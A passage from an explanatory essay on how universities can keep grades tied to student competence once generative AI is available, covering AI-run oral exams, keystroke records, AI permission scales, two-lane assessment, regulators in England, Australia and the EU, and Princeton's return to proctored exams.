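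Departments can divide the work among several people. One course described at the workshop ran code reviews for 200 students with ten to fifteen teaching assistants. The assistants all sat in on the first round to agree on standards, then took three or four teams each. This reduces the hours per person but not the total, and it adds training time.

### Oral exams run by AI

A language model can examine many students at once. Ipeirotis and Rizakos used a voice agent to conduct the final exam for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. The exam covered each student's project and then a business case from the course, and lasted 22 minutes on average in the first term and 30 in the second. Three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) marked each transcript separately, then marked it again after receiving one another's marks and reasons.

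Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that voice and marking cost about 11 cents a minute once a course exceeds what a basic subscription covers. At that price, 300 fifteen-minute oral exams would cost about $500, while one human examiner would cost $1,875 at the $25 an hour they assume. Staff would still have to write the exam, which took Ipeirotis and Rizakos four to eight hours, and check doubtful marks.

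In the autumn, the three models gave identical scores on 29% of the criteria before reading one another's marks and on 74% afterwards. The spring figures were 49% and 86%. Agreement after reading is weak evidence of accuracy, because markers who have read one another's reasons are no longer independent and may have agreed on a mistake. The course instructor also marked the autumn exams, more generously than two of the models, and then accepted most of the stricter marks after seeing the models' evidence. This comparison was not blind. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they have not yet tested the marks against independent experts or checked whether they are fair to different groups of students.

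In the two terms, 70% and 66% of survey respondents said the exam tested their actual understanding, but 83% and 63% found it more stressful than a written exam. Some of the problems were technical. The agent often asked several questions at once, and when instructed to choose a case at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. It also interrupted students who paused to think, asking whether they were still there. Ipeirotis and Rizakos raised the time limit for silence from 5 seconds to 15, but the interruptions continued, and they would be even worse for a student with a stammer.

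Students took the exam at home and had to record themselves on a webcam, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that they can't fully prevent a second AI system from feeding a student answers through a headset. An oral exam taken at home is harder to outsource than an essay, but it is less secure than an exam taken in an exam hall.

Challen and Zilles built a typed version and tried it with 11 students in an AI literacy course. The trial included one supervised session on locked-down computers. One model generated the questions and replies the student saw, while a second, hidden model tracked the marks and selected the next topic. A typical attempt cost 27 cents. None of the marks counted towards a grade.

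Before the course, the researchers tested the system on 11 simulated students, including some that tried to trick it into revealing answers. A model playing a weak student might still answer questions about a real subject correctly, so the researchers invented a scientific method for the exam. After revisions, the system passed all 619 automated checks.

The system still graded the real students too generously. When a different model marked the finished transcripts, it matched only 35% of the original grades. The original system had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, and the new marker gave it to 2. The model that had run the exams was also stricter when it marked complete transcripts, so the problem was mostly caused by marking during the conversation. This gave students too much credit for points drawn out by detailed follow-up questions. The two researchers then marked ten of the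 transcripts themselves and agreed on six.

These trials were small and used models that newer ones have since surpassed. They show that AI can hold a useful exam conversation cheaply, and a person can easily check a mark against the transcript. They don't yet justify letting a model decide who passes.

### Drafts, version histories and keystrokes

A teacher who can't talk to every student might look at how each one worked. If a student writes in the first draft of a finance essay that yields fall when prices fall, and corrects this a week later, the teacher can see a mistake and a correction that the final version alone wouldn't show. *AI Misuse in Education Is a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues for treating revisions as evidence of learning, partly because they help teachers spot misconceptions and ask informed questions.

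Keystroke records can show whether a student composed a text or copied it, because people pause, delete and go back much more when composing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites recent studies in which such patterns distinguished real composition from copied or AI-generated text. According to the paper, these patterns would probably help most in supervised or computer-based tests that keep detailed logs.

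Students at home have more opportunity to fake a record of their work. They can ask a model for a rough plan, a flawed first draft and an improved second one, then submit them over three weeks. Teachers in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* mostly valued logs and reflections as aids to learning but didn't trust them for grading. Students left out some of their AI use, or declared none to avoid describing it. One teacher proposed video reflections, which would be harder to generate, but another who had set video assignments found that students had AI write the script.

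Even a genuine record mainly shows who wrote the text. A student can type an essay honestly, with many pauses and corrections, and still not understand bonds. Records may also make honest students look suspicious if they plan on paper, dictate, or write everything in one sitting.

Being watched is itself a burden on students. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026), a study of beginning programmers, reviews earlier work on a course that required keystroke logging. Students saw the logging as a way to catch cheating and reported both benefits and drawbacks. Researchers later let students delete parts of their history, which gives students more privacy but leaves gaps in the evidence. The Provena tool keeps the full history of edits and shows where each section came from, so a teacher can look at the evidence instead of relying on a flag.

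Checking the records of 300 students at five minutes each takes 25 hours, enough time to have a five-minute conversation with each student instead. Talking to students while they work produces a record that is much harder to fake, but it can take a great deal of time. Wright and Ji describe a master's programme at Manchester whose supervision logs include about five hours of conversation per student, which would come to 1,500 hours for 300 students.

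### Tasks that permit AI

Teachers can also let students use a model and mark what they do with it. The idea is that even if a model does much of the work, students still have to decide what to ask for, notice what is wrong and defend their choices. These tasks can include the extended work that exams leave out. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* describes an advanced programming course whose instructor set a project too big for students to finish and spent ten minutes of each class negotiating what they could skip. The instructor concluded that the course had really been teaching students to break problems into parts.

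A finished project can also be misleading, as another course with 700 students shows. Students designed their own programs, explained the design in writing and made a short video. About half met or exceeded the usual standard. But failure rates on the course's in-person tests rose, and the instructor thought students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't". The instructor could also see at once that their code was poor, but doubted that the teaching assistants could. Marking took an enormous amount of staff time. There was no comparison group, so other changes might explain the higher failure rates.

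The workshop collected teachers' accounts but did not measure anything, so it can't show whether two markers would agree about a student's judgment. Marks for judgment may also partly reflect students' access to AI and willingness to use it. A student who pays for a better model may submit a better project, and one who avoids AI on ethical grounds may submit a worse one. If everyone uses the same model, no student gains an advantage from access alone. But a very strong model may leave students with little to judge, especially on introductory topics.

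The finance tutor could give students a model's answer with a planted mistake, such as "The thirty-year bond falls less, because its holder has more time to recover the loss", and ask them to find and correct it. A student working at home could ask another model to do this. When one teacher at the workshop asked students to evaluate AI output, the students had AI write the evaluations too. The task works well in a supervised room without a model, but there it is just a good question in an ordinary exam. To find out how well students use a model, an examiner would have to provide one in the room and watch them use it.

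Sometimes an assessment should measure how well a student works with a language model. A bank whose analysts use models every day may want to know this about a graduate, and Scharaschkin thinks exams should probably test it as well. This skill is different from unaided understanding, and if a department averages the marks for the two, a high mark could easily hide a low one.

### Coursework without the certificate

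In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's university regulator, advised universities that assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective. The Guardian summarised this as a return to traditional exams. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that the regulator also supports innovative assessments that integrate AI, and that secure assessments don't have to be traditional. Rust thinks it would be a mistake to undo decades of reform just to keep AI out. Assessment can also give students practice and feedback, and the coursework that does this is the "formative baby" of the title.

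Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, says in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that in-person exams are a poor test of students' skills. Luckin told Pozniak that "retreating entirely to 1995" postpones the problem without solving it.

Coate and Luckin are right that exams miss a lot, but that doesn't make an unsupervised essay any better at showing who wrote it. Rust's defence of coursework is stronger because it doesn't depend on coursework being a reliable measure of ability. Students can learn a great deal by writing an essay themselves, even if the finished essay proves nothing about what they can do.

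Exams alone don't ensure that students practice. In the Chinese county, monthly closed-book exams gave accurate grades, but most established AI users still outsourced their homework. Outsourcing also makes feedback less useful, because comments on a paragraph that a model wrote don't address the student's own mistakes.

Short oral exams could make coursework harder to outsource without making it the main basis for certifying what students know again. Suppose a lecturer sets five assignments and, after each one, questions a random fifth of the 300 students for 15 minutes each. That takes 15 hours per assignment, or 75 in total, the same as examining everyone once at the end. About 33% of students would never be called, so the oral exams couldn't fairly decide everyone's grade. But every student would have a reason to be ready to explain every assignment, and those who couldn't would find out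 before the final exam. One teacher in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* calls in an unannounced selection of students each week, but gave no figures on whether they learn more.

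## What norms would keep grades tied to competence?

Supervised exams and random oral exams test what students can do without a language model, but most students will graduate into jobs where they always have one. A student who can't say which of two bonds will fall further in price might fairly ask why that matters when a model can answer in seconds. If universities have no good answer, they should let students use models in assessments and grade what students produce with them.

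### If the model is always there

People who make this argument often compare language models with calculators. Schools once feared that pupils who used calculators would never learn arithmetic, but most now allow them for much of their maths, and few people think less of an engineer who can't work out a square root by hand.

Schools still test arithmetic, though, and students in England sit one of their three GCSE maths papers without a calculator. A calculator also does much less than a model. To price the thirty-year bond with a calculator, a student has to know that the price is a sum of discounted payments, set up the sum and type it in. A student who pastes the tutor's question into a model doesn't need to know any of that. The comparison is therefore a good argument for letting students hand over a step they could specify, but a weak argument for letting them hand over the whole task.

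Another argument comes from the philosophy of mind, where Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person always carries it and trusts its contents. Their example was Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while other people would remember it. By the same reasoning, the finance student and the model might form one competent system, and an exam without the model would be like testing Otto without his notebook.

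Even if this is right about minds, it doesn't help an employer much. Otto filled the notebook himself, and nobody else has a copy. The bank can use the same model as every graduate it might hire, so it needs to know what the graduate would add:

value added = quality of person and model together − quality of model alone

A department that provides a model in an exam should report the model's own score beside each student's. Suppose the model would score 80 by itself. One student scores 92 with it, another 80, and a third 71 after replacing right answers with wrong ones. The 80 looks like a good mark on an ordinary transcript, but the student who got it added nothing to the model's score.

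Others want assessments to resemble real work. A talk on the podcast of Britain's Quality Assurance Agency (QAA) calls this "future-authentic" assessment, which prepares students for the world they will work in rather than the one their teachers knew. Analysts will use language models, so some tasks should include one. But analysts also meet clients who expect an immediate answer, and they handle documents that the bank won't let them paste into a chatbot, so a realistic course would test those situations too.

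### What a graduate still has to know

Webb-Davies, a former teacher of English for academic purposes, and Alex Scharaschkin of AQA both argue that people need to know a field to use AI well in it. Anyone who doesn't know the field is just trusting the model.

How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. If analysts run *N* valuations through a model that gets a share *e* of them wrong, and analysts who understand bonds catch a share *d*₁ of the errors while the others catch *d*₀, then understanding prevents

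*N* × *e* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

errors. With invented figures of 1,000 valuations, an error rate of 2%, and catch rates of 80% and 10%, that is 14 errors. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it is less than one. One error might still cost a pension fund millions, but the argument from checking clearly gets weaker as models improve. A second model could also do some of the checking, although models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

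Unaided competence matters for more than checking, because advanced skills often depend on basic ones. Judging what a rate rise does to a pension fund, for example, takes the same reasoning as comparing two bonds, applied to more payments. Webb-Davies saw the problem in language teaching years before ChatGPT, when students began handing in machine-translated essays far better than anything they could write themselves. Having access to a language is different from being able to use it, and Webb-Davies thinks the same is true of any discipline. The QAA talk recommends "reverse scaffolding", in which students start using AI for a task once they can do it themselves.

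However, it is hard to know which basic skills matter. Times Higher Education reported that Phillip Dawson told a conference he can't do referencing by hand and doesn't care. Trials have shown that people who let a model do the work can learn less of the skill they are practising, but the trials haven't followed anyone long enough to show which missing skills cause trouble years later. Teachers therefore have to judge which skills matter from how the skills in their subject build on one another.

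A bank that sees a high mark in finance will probably assume that the graduate understands bonds. If the mark was for work done with a model, the school could say so on the transcript. The grade would then no longer mislead anyone, but the student still wouldn't have learned how bonds work. A mark for work with a model also goes out of date quickly, because next year's model may do the part for which the student earned credit.

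### Which abilities need an unaided test?

These arguments suggest a test that teachers can apply to each ability on a syllabus. Students should have to show an ability unaided if any of these is true:

- they will need it to notice a model's mistakes, and the mistakes could be costly
- later parts of the course or the job build on it
- they will have to use it when they can't consult a model.

Students may use a tool for work that isn't part of what they are meant to learn. Dawson draws a similar distinction between busy work, which students may offload, and work that is intrinsic to what they are learning. *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (2025) likewise advises course coordinators to decide separately for each component of an assessment whether to allow AI. If the aim is that students can analyse a system, for example, a coordinator may let them use AI to improve the English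 of their reports.

The table applies the test to the finance course and to an introductory programming course.

| Course | Ability | Unaided? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Explaining which bonds a rate rise hurts most | Yes | Analysts need it to spot wrong answers, and portfolio management builds on it |
| Finance | Setting up the sum for a bond's price | Yes | A student who can't do this can't check a valuation |
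| Finance | Working out the sum to the last cent | No | A spreadsheet does it, and a rough estimate exposes large errors |
| Finance | Formatting references | No | Nothing else in the course depends on it |
| Programming | Finding the fault in a short program | Yes | Programmers have to check code that a model wrote |
| Programming | Writing a short program from scratch | Depends on the students | Later courses build on it for future programmers |
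| Programming | Remembering the names of functions | No | Students can look them up, and a wrong name usually causes an obvious error |
| Programming | Building a large application | No | Professionals will do this with a model, and a teacher can ask about the design |

Whether a course should test writing a program from scratch depends on its students as well as its subject. Biologists who only need to run and adjust other people's scripts may never have to write one, so a course for them could test reading code instead. What courses should test will also change as models do. If models stop making mistakes that a graduate could catch, the first reason to test an ability disappears, but the other two may remain.

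The test doesn't require an exam for every piece of work, because a department might need to see students demonstrate each essential ability unaided only once or twice in a degree. It also doesn't justify unaided exams on everything that exams have traditionally covered.

### Instructions that students can ignore

Once a department has decided which abilities students must show unaided, it has to make sure they do. Many universities have relied on instructions. The University of Leeds uses a traffic-light system, with red for no AI, amber for limited use and green for encouraged use. The University of Melbourne requires students to attach a statement of how they used AI.

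*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) argues that neither approach can secure validity. It distinguishes discursive changes, which only alter what teachers tell students, from structural changes, which alter the task. Corbin, Dawson and Liu explain the idea to general readers, with examples, in Stuff's *Assessment in the age of AI* (2025). Telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is discursive. Replacing the essay with a series of pieces written in class, so that a teacher can watch the work develop, is structural.

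The best-known set of instructions is the AI Assessment Scale. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports that it is available in more than thirty languages. The table applies the scale's five levels to the bond paragraph, following *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024).

| Level | What the student may do | The bond paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing with AI | The student writes it alone |
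| 2. Ideas and structure | Brainstorm and outline, with no AI text in the final version | A model lists points, and the student writes them up |
| 3. Editing | Have AI improve the student's own text, and attach the original | A model polishes the student's sentences |
| 4. AI completes parts of the task | Use AI for specified parts, cite it and evaluate the result | A model writes the paragraph, and the student criticises it |
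| 5. Full AI | Use AI throughout, without marking which parts it wrote | The student and the model write it together |

(The creators later renamed the levels. *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026) gives the newer names as No AI, AI planning, AI collaboration, Full AI and AI exploration.)

A student who wants to cheat can have a model write the paragraph at any of the first three levels, and the tutor will see much the same text. At level 3, the model can also write the clumsy "original". In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, Carrigan (2026) sums up three assumptions that Corbin and colleagues find in such schemes: that students understand the categories, that they comply voluntarily, and that someone can check that they did.

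The boundaries between permitted levels of AI use are unclear. If a student asks a model to make a sentence clearer and it adds the word "discounted", the change could count as editing or as supplying the finance knowledge. Bassett (2026), in *Blinded by the (traffic) lights*, complains that the same piece of work can comply with one level and violate a neighbouring one. Students also have strong reasons not to comply, and the evidence on detection shows that teachers can't reliably check whether they do. Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion". Real traffic lights work partly because cameras and police enforce them and because running a red light is dangerous, but neither applies to a red label on an essay.

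In the invented class from earlier, a good essay raised the chance that a student understood bonds to only 61% when everyone who didn't understand them had help. For a ban to raise that to 80%, about 79% of the students who didn't understand bonds would have to obey it, even though they have the most to gain from breaking it. Those who broke it would be far more likely to hand in a good essay, so among students who didn't understand bonds, the mark would partly measure who broke the rules.

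When students must declare whether they used a model, one who admits it may get a lower mark or attract suspicion, and one who denies it is hard to contradict. Severe penalties don't make lies easier to detect. In November 2026, the head of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, warned that pupils could lose an entire A-level or GCSE for using AI in coursework without disclosing it, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026). The warning may deter some pupils, but it also gives those who have already used AI improperly a strong reason to keep quiet.

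Universities can make declarations of AI use more useful by asking for specifics and keeping them separate from grading. *Structuring Transparency* proposes forms tailored to each task. A programming student, for example, might report using a model to find a bug instead of ticking a box for "AI". Teachers should learn more from these forms about how honest students use models, but the forms can't reveal use that students don't report.

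Corbin and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and their distinction between instructions and changes to the task is less sharp than it looks. "No phones in the exam hall" is an instruction, but it works only because someone is watching. A required draft changes the task, but a model can write the draft. The effect of either depends on whether it limits what students can do or lets the assessor see what they did. Corbin and colleagues partly allow for this. They suggest authenticated checkpoints, such as live discussions of a student's developing ideas, and later tasks that build on earlier work, as quoted in *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025).

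### The defence of permission scales

The scale's creators concede most of this. Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, writes that teachers can't make an assessment secure by showing students the scale and asking them to stay at level 2. He describes the scale as a framework for designing assessments. A teacher should choose the level first and then change the task, the evidence students provide and the marking criteria to fit. In a 2025 commentary, Perkins and the scale's other creators criticise schools that attach unenforceable "No AI" labels or relabel an assessment without changing it.

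Bassett sees this as a way of avoiding criticism, because the scale's defenders keep explaining what it isn't for. That is fair where a university still relies on the labels for security, but less fair to a teacher who uses the scale to plan a task and then supervises the part that must be done without AI.

The main evidence for the scale comes from British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students, most of whom speak English as an additional language. The university banned generative AI in written work in early 2023 and later adopted the scale. Furze and colleagues report that misconduct cases involving AI fell significantly after the change and that engagement with the technology increased. But a university that permits more will find fewer violations even if students behave as before. The number of cases also doesn't show whether the marks reflected what students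 knew. Two of the researchers worked at the university, and all four helped to develop the scale.

Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, makes a better case for clear instructions. Many students want to learn and to follow the rules, and they can't do either if they don't know what their teachers expect. Discussing the rules also helps a department work out shared norms. Carrigan doubts that large courses have the resources to make the structural changes that Corbin and colleagues want, at least soon enough to prevent a collapse of trust in degrees. Digital platforms could help courses handle the number of students, but work done on them is less secure, and security is much of the reason for the changes.

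Rules also need to be clear, because a panel can hardly be fair in punishing a student for breaking a rule that nobody explained. The OIA's *Casework note*, from the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, tells universities to make clear what use of AI is acceptable.

An unenforced instruction to work without a language model is what economists call "cheap talk", because it takes no effort to give and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still change what people do when both sides want the same thing. On an ungraded problem sheet, the tutor and a student who wants to learn both benefit if the student works alone, so the instruction is useful. But a student may gain by ignoring it on an essay that decides a degree class. Instructions can therefore protect some of the learning from practice, but they can't make a high-stakes grade trustworthy.

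### Two lanes

The University of Sydney divides assessments into two lanes. Students complete Lane 1 assessments in person under secure, controlled conditions. Lane 2 is open, and the university doesn't try to control AI use there. Danny Liu, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap*, also co-wrote the 2023 account of the two lanes. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes a similar model at the University of Bath, where each assessment must either take place in a closed environment without AI or assume that students will use it.

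The two lanes improve on a five-level scale because neither relies on students' promises about AI use. Students in a secure assessment can't easily use a model, and in an open one they are allowed to. A take-home essay with a ban on AI fits in neither lane, so the university has to supervise it or redesign it.

Corbin and colleagues warn, however, that labelling an unchanged essay "open" preserves the same illusion. If the finance tutor simply permits AI for the bond paragraph, the mark still can't show who understands bonds. The tutor could use the paragraph for practice and feedback, or set a larger task that a model can't finish well alone.

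The way a university combines the two lanes matters as much. If secure work counts for a share *w* of the final mark, then

final mark = *w* × secure mark + (1 − *w*) × open mark

A student who gets 35 in the secure exam and 90 for open coursework gets 62.5 overall if the two count equally. With a pass mark of 40, this student fails only if the exam counts for more than about 91% of the total. Changing the weights is therefore a poor safeguard, and it would be better to require students to pass the secure part separately. That sets a minimum, but it doesn't stop open marks from inflating the grades of students who pass. To address that, a university could base the degree class on secure work or print the two marks side by side.

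Some academics think the division is too rigid. UNSW's *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* suggests that an unsupervised honours thesis might still be valid, depending on how it is structured, how it relates to other assessments and how well the educator knows the student, while online reflective notes might not be. This fits the view of validity as a matter of evidence. A supervisor who has discussed a thesis with a student every fortnight has much more evidence than a lecturer who has never spoken to most of the 300 students on a course.

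*Beyond Scales* (Furze, 2026) raises two other problems. Many disabled students use assistive technology that now includes AI. A ban on technology could disadvantage them, but if they get an exemption, others may accuse them of exploiting it. A university could approve tools that read questions aloud or take dictation but not tools that answer questions, although products increasingly do both.

The other problem is AI in wearable devices such as glasses. Furze describes an argument by Corbin, Sharpe and Dawson that AI can be kept out of an exam only if using it is separate from the student's own thinking and produces behaviour that somebody could notice. Wearable devices weaken both conditions. Invigilators can make students take off smart glasses only if they can recognise them, and some students will need prescription lenses. Secure assessment is a matter of degree, and universities will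 have to keep testing how secure their exam halls are.

Schools can also misapply the two-lane model. Furze has seen some use it to justify more high-stakes exams, although school teachers have smaller classes than university lecturers and see their pupils much more often. A teacher who watches 25 pupils write every week has less need for a separate secure lane.

### England and Australia

English universities have a legal reason to keep grades tied to competence. The Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* requires that "each assessment is valid and reliable". After universities asked how such conditions apply to AI, the regulator published guidance in November 2026, along with a study it did with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching.

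Between June and September 2026, the researchers spoke to more than 300 students and staff. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* that 91 were students or student representatives and that the study covered at least 127 institutions. The evidence came mostly from round tables, workshops and interviews, so it shows the range of problems but not how common they are. Some students felt pressed to use AI because it seemed the surest way to a good grade, even when they doubted it would help them learn. Many were frustrated that their universities couldn't tell AI-generated work from their own.

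The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that AI seriously threatens the validity of unsupervised assessments, and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed their AI policy. It often prefers assessments that keep AI out because they give more confidence that the knowledge is the student's own. Tasks that include AI need careful design to keep the results valid and reliable.

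Rust objected to The Guardian's summary of this advice, but McVitty criticises the advice itself. She finds the conclusions fairly obvious, and thinks universities need to know how to make the changes more than they need to hear why. Many are already trying, with little money and much internal disagreement. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the two organisations behind the study, accept that heavy-handed regulation could hold back useful experiments.

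Read literally, the rule that *each* assessment must be valid is hard to reconcile with two lanes. An open essay can't validly show that a student understands bonds unaided. It can satisfy the rule only if the university makes a weaker claim, such as that the student can produce a sound analysis with a model's help. That would be useful because course teams would have to write down what each mark means.

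In 2024, Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, asked every provider for a plan to deal with the risks of generative AI. Its 2025 guidance lets providers verify learning across a whole degree, in every unit of study, or through a mixture of the two. TEQSA later commissioned a resource on what students should learn now, and Webb-Davies describes its framework as built on deep knowledge of a discipline. Verifying learning across a degree takes fewer exams than verifying it in every unit, but a student who has outsourced two years of work may find out very late what they haven't learned.

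### Princeton brings in proctors

For 133 years, Princeton University gave exams without supervision. Under the Honor Code of 1893, students signed a pledge that they hadn't cheated and promised to report anyone who had. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) explains why the university's leaders wanted to change this. AI on a small device makes cheating easier to do and harder for other students to see. Students have also become reluctant to report one another openly, for fear of being shamed on social media. In a 2025 survey by the student newspaper, cited in WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*, 44.6% of final-year students said they knew of violations they hadn't reported.

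Princeton's faculty voted on 11 May 2026, with one vote against, to have instructors supervise all in-class exams from 1 July (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). Students were more divided. Of 806 surveyed, 50.1% supported proctoring and 44.9% opposed it. Some opponents thought it broke the trust between faculty and students on which the honor code depends.

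Under Princeton's new proctoring rule, students still sign the pledge, and a student committee still decides cases. Proctors act as witnesses and don't interfere during the exam. The rule doesn't cover problem sets, papers or take-home exams, though Princeton has already replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones. Stanford has gone less far, allowing but not requiring proctoring of in-person assessments since 1 September 2026.

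Princeton's leaders expect proctors to deter cheating, though not to end it, and to provide better evidence when a case reaches the committee, which could protect innocent students as well as catch guilty ones. The old code was a serious attempt to make honesty a shared norm, and unlike most AI policies, it covered work done in a room where other students could see what happened. Once those students could no longer see the cheating, or were afraid to report it, holding the exam in a classroom was not enough to make it secure.

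### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates software that judges students, and leaves the rules on students' own use of models to schools and universities. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate learning outcomes, decide on admissions, determine what level of education someone should receive, or watch for prohibited behaviour during tests. These categories cover exam-marking models and most AI proctoring software. It is less clear whether they cover detection software that a university runs on take-home essays.

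Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Universities that use these systems have to assign trained staff to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The Act could reduce unfair marking, such as the penalties some models gave for clumsy or informal English. It does little to prevent grades that certify competence a student lacks, because an automated marker could meet every requirement and still award full marks to a paragraph another model wrote.

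### Habits for students

Regulators cannot make students practise, so students need habits they see a point in. Some popular advice about such habits has better evidence than the rest.

Teachers often tell students to attempt a problem before asking a model. Students who do this can see where they are stuck and compare their attempt with the model's answer. But there is little direct evidence for the advice. In the Berlin trial, students who had to read alone before using an AI tutor seemed to gain less. Reading alone differs from attempting a problem, so the trial doesn't refute the advice, but it is a reason not to assume that delaying AI use helps by itself.

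The evidence is better for making an attempt after reading a model's explanation, since people retain a text better when they recall it than when they reread it. Students can therefore close the explanation and write it out themselves, though the experiments on recall didn't involve chatbots.

"Be able to explain what you submit" is also a good rule because teachers can check it by asking, unlike a rule about how much help a student had at home. It applies equally to help from a friend, a parent or a model. The main trials of chatbots didn't test whether this rule improves learning, and it probably does little if nobody asks students to explain their work. It also sets too low a standard for courses in which students must learn to produce something themselves, such as code.

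Webb-Davies suggests that students ask themselves, "if the tool were taken away, what would be left?" The fluency illusion may lead them to guess wrong, so they would get a better answer by working without the tool for ten minutes.

### Habits for teachers

Webb-Davies also thinks teachers should give reasons before rules. Rules differ between modules and contradict each other. A student who understands the reason for practising can apply it to situations no rule covers. Trials of advice on how to use AI, such as those in Chile and at Nottingham, have had mixed results, so reasons alone may not be enough when a deadline is close.

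The evidence is stronger for teachers building AI tools into their own courses, as in the trial across 19 universities, though the course redesign may explain part of the gain. Teachers can adopt two other habits without needing a trial to justify them. They can put each assignment through a current model before setting it, to see what a student could hand in without knowing the subject. They should also be open about their own use of AI if they expect students to be. The Office for Students recommends that universities tell students where they have used AI in teaching materials and feedback.

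### Study modes

Developers can also change their products. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each added a study mode to their chatbots, in which the chatbot asks questions, gives hints and breaks a problem into steps before it gives an answer.

The trials with analytics students in China and school classes in Sierra Leone give the idea some support. But the analytics students used ordinary ChatGPT more than the guided version, and the classes in Sierra Leone used Google's study mode during lessons. A student working alone to a deadline can usually switch study mode off with a click.

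A school could therefore ask for accounts that default to study mode, or that let only a teacher turn it off. A default is easy to set up and would help students who don't think about the setting. A lock would stop other students from turning study mode off, but they could still open a different chatbot. It could also hinder students who already understand the basics and just need a quick answer. Neither can make a take-home grade trustworthy, because a student needs only one unrestricted model to write the essay.

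For the same reason, developers can't do much by having models refuse to do homework. The question about the two-year and thirty-year bonds looks the same whether a student, a journalist or someone with savings to invest asks it. An agent that logs in to a course platform and takes a graded quiz under a student's name is a much clearer case, and developers could reasonably agree that their agents should refuse. Nearly all developers would have to join the agreement, because students who wanted to cheat would switch to any agent that still took quizzes.
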